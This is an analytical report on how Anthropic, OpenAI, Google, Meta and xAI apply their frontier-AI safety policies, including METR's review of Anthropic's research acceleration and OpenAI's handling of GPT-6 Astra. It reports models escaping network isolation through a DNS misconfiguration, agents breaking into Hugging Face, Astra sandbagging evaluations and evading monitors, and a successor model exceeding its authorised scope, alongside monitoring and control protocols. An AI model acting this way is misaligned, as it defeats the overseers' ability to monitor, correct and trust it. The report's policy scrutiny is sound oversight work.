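METR had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning on this subject. Anthropic's February Risk Report argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, even though Anthropic had given METR additional non-public material. METR published an original and an updated version of the review. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report and promised a further review if the revision materially affected METR's opinions.

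### METR's access and its terms

On 5 November, METR published a review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August Risk Report and a broader study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic's policy did not require an outside review of the report because the company had not concluded that any of its models was "highly capable", although its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one.

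METR read the unredacted Risk Report for its review and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR therefore considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

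The broader study ran from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it received. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about autonomous research. METR interviewed key staff about 15 times, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. It also met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

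METR then sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it. METR could also freely publish its broad conclusions about risk, which let it warn the public, but the terms did not let it show most of its reasons.

METR had some independence from Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. It also needs their cooperation for future studies, which might make it more cautious about criticising them. In this case, METR reached conclusions less comfortable than Anthropic's published ones. thezvi recounts that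 METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

### How METR reached 1.9

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the policy's example, that interval would correspond to between 27-fold and about 470-fold growth in a year.

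According to thezvi, including unreleased models raises this estimate from about 1.7, in the system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9. He argues that these models also rule out a reading that the released models alone could support, in which progress jumped once at Mythos and then continued at the old rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

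METR's overall judgement was less precise than the benchmark calculation. It thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

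METR's text, which uncutnews.ch republished in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives reasons why the broad estimate could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because the index has at times understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

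Faster progress alone would not meet the threshold, so METR also looked at the cause. It was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up by October came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

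That share affects whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Suppose progress went from a speed of 1 to a speed of 2, and AI supplied 80% of the increase. Without AI, the speed would have been 1.2, and 2 is only about 1.7 times that. Progress would have doubled compared with the past but not compared with what Anthropic could have expected without AI. Version 3.4 requires both, so Anthropic would not have met the threshold. This calculation is crude because it ignores any help that AI gave before October 2025, and counting that help would raise the 1.7 figure. METR's wide uncertainty also applies to every number in the calculation.

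Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR found these answers hard to interpret. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and even a real twelvefold gain in their output would not necessarily speed up model development as much, since experiments still take time and computing power.

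METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. It found no significant evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. The finding matters because the threshold requires a trend that seems likely to accelerate further. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its latest assessment.

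### What the redactions kept from readers

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can see the AECI estimate and METR's conclusions, but not Anthropic's forecasts for future models, nor most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure or the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

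Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about.

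This is a good argument for hiding research methods and perhaps some results for unreleased models, but a weaker one for telling the public only "less than a factor of 2" when the private figures implied 1.97. Because 1.97 is so close to the threshold, publishing it would have shown readers how urgent the matter was without revealing to competitors how to reproduce the speed-up. METR later published the figure, which suggests that Anthropic could have disclosed it in August.

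Because of the redactions, outsiders also could not settle disagreements among people who had seen more of the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the broader study and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Her comment may be consistent with the majority view about 15 July, because the study drew on data through October, including data on two models that Anthropic finished training after the Risk Report's cutoff. But readers cannot tell how much those models affected the study's findings. thezvi endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wanted legislators to see the full report.

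### From "may imminently meet" to a determination

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR completed its work, so it also had to describe its business risks to investors. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus. In the filing, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after the acceleration had happened.

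On 2 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus to admit that it had in the past identified such an acceleration only afterwards, and to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's two documents followed on 5 November. In the Mythos 5.2 card, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it believed the model had not met the threshold but called this view "uncertain".

In the next day's amendment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The amendment removed an earlier sentence saying Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic said it was still assessing the underlying data and evaluating the implications. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its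 policy page.

There is good reason to let expectations count, because benchmark scores show the effects of research that has already taken place. If Anthropic waited for the scores to prove a doubling, the accelerated research could be well under way before any extra safeguard applied. A determination based on forecasts gives the company time to act. Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration strengthens the case for using forecasts.

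Forecasts are also harder to check. METR could examine what had happened to Anthropic's models, but the prospectus does not identify the future models behind the determination or give the amount and timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Anthropic made the determination early, as a precaution, or late, when it had little choice given the evidence. METR's figure of 1.97 and its estimate of 1.9 suggest that the company was very close to the threshold well before November.

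McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood under the policy. Anthropic also said in the Mythos 5.2 card that it planned to publish more soon about overall trends in acceleration.

### What the determination requires

The policy defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes "crosses the threshold" for automated research. This definition works well for a model that could replace the company's researchers, but less well when the whole company's progress doubles, since several models, the staff and their tools may all contribute without any single model crossing the threshold.

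Anthropic must obtain outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the company significantly redacts the public version. On a narrow reading, a determination about expected models doesn't trigger this rule, because a Risk Report covers only models that Anthropic has already deployed, publicly or internally, by the report's coverage date. Anthropic had not publicly identified any of those models as highly capable.

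The policy can be read more broadly, because it also states that the threshold is meant to reflect the definition of highly capable models. If the company has met the threshold, the models most responsible for its acceleration could reasonably count as highly capable, even if none of them would meet the threshold alone. This reading better suits the purpose of outside review, because the risk comes from the pace of research as a whole. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means, so an outsider can't insist on this reading.

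METR's findings also bear on the redaction condition. If an experienced reviewer believes the public version understated the acceleration, there is at least a serious case that readers of that version could not meaningfully assess Anthropic's conclusions. But METR's opinion has no effect under the policy unless the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust agrees with it.

The duties to delay, in Appendix A, can apply before Anthropic has finished a highly capable model, provided it "will imminently develop" one. If the models behind the November determination are imminent, that condition may already be met. But the duties apply only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, which would be difficult to show. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Dario Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often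 only a few months apart.

The appendix's other duty applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about the safety of every competitor with a highly capable model. Anthropic had not publicly indicated that it had such evidence, so the determination alone did not oblige it to delay anything.

The policy lists what Anthropic "will" do at this threshold, but a footnote describes the list as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, not a set of additional plans. The list includes ambitious security projects, systematic tests of the models' alignment and an "eyes on everything" system that would log critical AI development and search the logs for threats. It also includes Risk Reports reviewed by at least one outside expert, with no mention of redactions. Because it is only an overview, the list itself did not require Anthropic to have all of this in place when it met the threshold. The stricter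 condition for outside review still applies, and the remaining items are mostly Roadmap goals. Anthropic had scheduled the comprehensive logging for January 2027, two months after it determined that it had met the threshold.

The recommendations for the whole industry are tougher, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them if other developers do not. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not use its products or stolen weights to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It should make the same argument about malicious insiders with the highest access, and have controls that restrict even its chief executive. It should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

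Anthropic must discuss in its next Risk Report whether it has crossed the threshold and whether it meets the corresponding standards. The policy calls for that report between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. Anthropic could have to publish sooner, within 30 days, if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than those it has already analysed. A forecast about future models does not trigger that deadline, but a finding about Model 3 or Model 4 could.

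### The delayed training run

Anthropic nevertheless postponed pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports that the company had raised the safety and security standards it required before training the next generation. The new work included better protection of model weights and stronger alignment, and Anthropic planned to check significant algorithmic advances for safety before using them in training.

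Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects, mainly from the teams that handle pre-training, reinforcement learning and running models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These measures address some of the same problems as the policy's plans for the threshold, especially theft of the weights and poor visibility into AI development.

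According to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, research and development continued on a smaller scale during the delay. Anthropic also held back the full internal deployment of an advanced model for more testing and stronger monitoring. Internal deployment matters particularly for this threshold because a model can help build its successor even if the company never releases it.

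The policy probably did not require these measures. Any requirement would have come from Appendix A, and Anthropic was unlikely to meet the conditions there about competitors. Amodei himself called the measures "voluntary and unilateral actions". They fit the policy's looser statement that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Amodei also wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that is his own statement of intent and sets no criterion that an outsider could apply.

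The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will accept a disadvantage for safety when no rule requires it. Six weeks is a substantial delay when competitors are only a few months apart. But because the delay was voluntary, Anthropic also decides whether the work done by January is good enough. The legislation Amodei proposed in the same essay would require developers to assess risks to alignment, monitoring and security before training, and would let regulators block a training run whose risks were unacceptable.

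## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's duties to delay depend on what its competitors are doing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a simpler rule, at least on paper. If a model reaches the higher of the policy's two thresholds, OpenAI must stop development until it has specified what safeguards such a model needs. The rule first mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI found that an unreleased model called Astra might have crossed that threshold in cybersecurity. Less than four weeks later, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

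### Three categories and two thresholds

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025. Version 2 tracks three kinds of ability. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable and severe (thousands of casualties or economic damage on a similar scale). The harm must also have been impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented route.

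| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of practically important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
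| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The last of these is a much higher bar than the doubling in Anthropic's policy, although the two companies use different baselines.

A model rated High in any category needs security controls against theft and tampering. High biological or cyber ability also requires safeguards against misuse before outside release. Only High cyber ability clearly requires protection against a misaligned model during large-scale internal deployment. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* tentatively argues that High self-improvement ability should require this too, which seems right because that ability matters mainly in internal use.

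OpenAI also studies five Research Categories, which carry no firm duties. They include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, and the ability to undermine safeguards. Version 2 dropped persuasion because, OpenAI said, it did not fit the definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed out that version 1 had a Critical threshold for persuasion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate compliance framework, covers harmful manipulation.

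### The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive

Before a deployment, staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The SAG decides whether the model appears to have crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. If the model has crossed one, a second report lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger safeguards.

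The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the SAG's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can decide without the SAG, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the policy. Changes to the policy follow the same procedure, so the chief executive can approve them, whereas at Anthropic the board must approve policy changes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that outsiders should expect OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wants, and that neither the SAG nor the board is likely to object successfully.

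The leadership also decides how many people and how much money the work gets. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

Nearly every safeguard in the policy has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what this means in practice. Most of them are procedural and require OpenAI to identify the plausible routes to harm, match safeguards to each, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what result it must achieve. But OpenAI sets those results itself and doesn't have to publish them.

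For each way users could cause severe harm, OpenAI must establish at least one of three claims: the model will not give the necessary help even when users try to trick it, monitoring will catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. For misaligned models there are five possible claims, including that the model reliably follows instructions and that people and other AI systems would detect and stop harmful actions.

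According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough for these claims. The critique also argues that behavioural tests cannot provide strong evidence that a model is not scheming, because a scheming model could behave well throughout testing and take harmful actions only rarely afterwards.

A result for Astra illustrates the first problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried eight jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.915⁸, or about 51%. A real attacker would face other obstacles, since classifiers also check for misuse and Astra refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. The refusal rate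 alone therefore doesn't show whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the policy gives no figure that would settle the question, either for this safeguard or for all of them together.

### If a competitor is less careful

OpenAI may lower its requirements in a category if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

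*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes this clause overall, partly because OpenAI might find it easier to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. The critic does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its competitor, but thinks a public promise to do so is better than none.

The comparison is also weak. If the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it is met, and it is easier to meet when a dangerous system is already available, because a second one adds less risk.

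OpenAI might not need the adjustment clause. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A careless competitor could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary decision, without any public acknowledgement. OpenAI's announcements about Astra do not mention the clause, and outsiders cannot tell how much the baseline counted.

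### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations. It introduced stricter controls on the model's network access, tools and weights, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements and let the others continue.

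On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI attributed its slowdown to the evidence about Astra and to a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later wrote that the pause had followed the incident, so the pause may have begun before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical.

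OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, which made Astra the first model it had placed at that level.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that started when a hardened browser opened a file, broke out of the browser, and ran commands on the computer.

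OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that false alarms from the safeguards could stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

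### Whether OpenAI should have halted

If a model has Critical cyber ability, the policy requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Version 2 contains no such standard, and its appendix describes safeguards only for High models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the policy before any model reached the Critical level.

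OpenAI continued smaller-scale development of Astra under stricter controls. It restarted the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that the model was Critical.

The company has a defence based on the dates. The halt applies to models that have reached the threshold, and before September OpenAI had said only that Astra might have. When it confirmed the designation, it also said that safeguards at this level had to robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against hardened critical systems, and rapidly detect and contain seriously harmful actions that the model took on its own. OpenAI could argue that these requirements were the missing standard, and that no halt was necessary by then.

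This reading of the rule is possible but generous. The published standard is a short passage in a blog post and does not specify how well the safeguards must work. OpenAI may have had a more detailed standard internally, since it says new safety and security requirements were in place when it restarted the large run. Nobody outside OpenAI could check when it adopted them, or whether they were strict enough for a Critical model.

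The bigger problem is that OpenAI controls both when it finds a model Critical and when it specifies the standard. If it makes the finding only once the standard is ready, the halt never takes effect. There is no public evidence that OpenAI delayed the finding for this reason, and 25 days is not an unreasonable time to confirm a difficult result. A rule that applied as soon as OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability would have removed the problem, but it would also have stopped work on some models that turned out to be less dangerous.

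OpenAI expected to update the policy first but did not. This was a forecast rather than a promise, so it is hard to call the failure a breach, but it left OpenAI applying its most important rule without the standard the rule depends on.

### Safeguards during development

The policy also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk while a Critical model is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI has a stronger case that it met this requirement, because it said on 18 August that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

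OpenAI also built a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

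These measures came late for Astra. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. A duty that starts when tests reveal a Critical ability cannot protect the training that produced that ability, unless the company also tests the model during training. Version 2 provides for such tests if forecasts suggest a severe risk during development, but OpenAI makes those forecasts and chooses when to test.

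### The public evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI promised in the policy to publish the scope and results of its tests, its reasons for deployment and information about its safeguards. It published a system card on the day of Astra's release. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about "dots", which are always-on agents powered by Astra. The update is consistent with the policy, which calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model makes the old assessment inapplicable.

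OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings weaken the case for release because monitoring was OpenAI's second layer of protection if the model's alignment failed.

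OpenAI replied that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra generally behaved better than Sol. In simulated security tests without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. These results are encouraging, but good behaviour in tests is less convincing when a model has shown it can evade monitors. Version 2 lists requiring safeguards to hold up against this kind of ability as a "potential response". The overview does not explain how OpenAI established that they would.

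Outsiders could not easily repeat the most important tests. OpenAI's published cyber results came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not from the version ordinary customers received. The policy does not require OpenAI to publish the full reports that the SAG relied on. Outside testing is also optional, and OpenAI arranges it when it thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. Version 1 promised independent audits of the evaluation results, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accuses OpenAI of ignoring that promise and calls the new wording weaker but more honest.

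OpenAI said in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra. In November, it agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The agreement could make later decisions easier to check, but it came more than two months after OpenAI released Astra.

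If someone reports a violation of the policy, OpenAI promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but it does not promise to tell the public. A court may now examine some of the same conduct. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced a lawsuit on 16 November alleging that OpenAI misled the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI as responding that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

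### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

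The monitoring worked as OpenAI had described, but the network isolation failed. If OpenAI has evidence that a safeguard is not working, version 2 requires it to check the information and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. It does not explicitly require a pause during that review. However, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model, so it would be hard to justify continuing without knowing whether they were sufficient. The pause was therefore close to mandatory for any Critical models it covered, and more clearly voluntary for the rest.

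### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI had praised the first Astra for improving in this respect.

A successor to a Critical model would presumably be Critical too, so OpenAI could release it only with safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk. The test results would undermine a claim that the model reliably followed instructions. But under the policy, any one of the five claims about misalignment is enough if it adequately covers the route to harm. OpenAI could have argued that monitoring would catch the model when it went too far, or that restricted permissions would keep it from doing serious damage.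 If the SAG had accepted either argument, the policy would have allowed the release.

The policy required OpenAI to withhold the model only if it judged the other safeguards insufficient. OpenAI may have reached that conclusion, or it may have decided that an unreliable agent was a bad product. Either way, it accepted a commercial cost, which is some evidence that its internal tests can change its decisions. But OpenAI could still use the model internally, where a model that exceeds its authority may have access to more sensitive systems. The policy's duties during development would apply there.

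### The promised rewrite

OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI appears not to have published a version 3 by early December, so version 2 is still the policy to judge OpenAI by.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices. For High models, the proposal would move much of the scrutiny from release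 to training.

On 18 November, OpenAI described its practices more fully in *Managing frontier AI risk*. IT之家 reports that frontier training environments will no longer connect to the live internet, and that a new system called Control Room can stop further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a command. These measures are more concrete than most of version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But as long as they appear only in blog posts, OpenAI could, for instance, abandon the 30-minute rule for alerts without amending the framework or clearly breaking it.

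OpenAI has also asked the rest of the industry to accept stricter rules. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross each new capability threshold. The first requirement would be that people can monitor the models well enough. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to finish the safeguards for Astra's cyber abilities before training the model past the threshold, and to explain why a model harder to monitor than its predecessor should pass.

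## Google, Meta and xAI against their own promises

Google, Meta and xAI have all promised governments that they will publish a risk policy and follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI made the same promise but have given outsiders more detail to judge them by. For Google and xAI, some of the clearest evidence comes from two episodes in 2025 in which outsiders could tell that a document was late just by checking the date.

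### The Seoul commitments

Google, Meta and xAI were among the companies that promised, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The government published the commitments on 21 May 2024, during a summit it hosted with South Korea. Sixteen companies signed at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Samsung, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu among them. Others joined later, bringing the total to 20, according to Longterm Wiki.

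The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory ones, the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). There was already some reason to doubt such agreements, because Politico had reported a month earlier that three of the four developers that had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release had not yet done so.

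When the deadline arrived, the watchdog group The Midas Project checked the sixteen original signatories. Most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had still published nothing by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

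Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. The index grades AI companies on safety, and its reviewers gave those without a framework a little credit for having signed commitments. A company could therefore gain slightly from a promise it hadn't kept.

### The policies now in force

Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini models, has published four versions of its policy. The latest is version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from 17 April. It calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches these levels. Version 3.1 adds a higher security standard and, in some areas, Tracked Capability Levels. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*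 welcomes both additions but calls the new governance section thin. It finds that the policy still relies on Google's internal judgement, with little external accountability.

According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, a designated internal body must approve a documented safety case before Google DeepMind can broadly deploy a model. But the Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body, if any, can stop a release independently of Google's executives. Google DeepMind says it involves outsiders only "where required or appropriate". The institute also reports that Google has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its risk policy.

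Meta's earlier Frontier AI Framework described threats in unusually concrete terms. One scenario was a model that could, without any human help, break into a fully patched corporate network protected by multi-factor authentication. In 2026, Meta tested its Muse Spark model under an updated policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta says that this policy defines threat models, evaluation methods and deployment thresholds, and that it tested Muse Spark before and after applying safeguards.

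The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but thought its treatment of chemical and biological risks was inadequate. They also criticised Meta for not disclosing thresholds and for giving its board no power over deployment decisions. The institute recommends that Meta create a way to audit its framework. Staff could partly make up for the lack of outside checks by speaking publicly, but the reviewers found that Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

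xAI's policy, the newest of the three, took effect on 30 June 2026. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation (xAI, 2026). The company promises to do a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. But the policy contains no figure for an acceptable risk, and it refers to "risk tiers" for each category without defining them.

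Much of the rest of xAI's policy is optional. The company "may" revoke a user's access if they are using its systems in a critical incident, and it "may" temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would unjustifiably raise the risk. It promises to document its risk assessments but does not promise to publish them. The two-sentence governance section does not identify who decides whether a risk is acceptable.

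| Policy | Thresholds | Required action | Outside checks | Right to amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Named capability levels | Internal approval of a safety case before broad release | "Where required or appropriate" | Google DeepMind develops the policy as it identifies new risks |
| Meta, 2026 | Deployment thresholds, which reviewers called undisclosed | Testing against those thresholds | No audit mechanism, according to the Future of Life Institute | METR found an update clause in the previous policy |
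| xAI, June 2026 | Four risk areas, without figures | No release unless xAI finds the risk acceptable | No outside reviewer named | xAI "may change" its approach over time |

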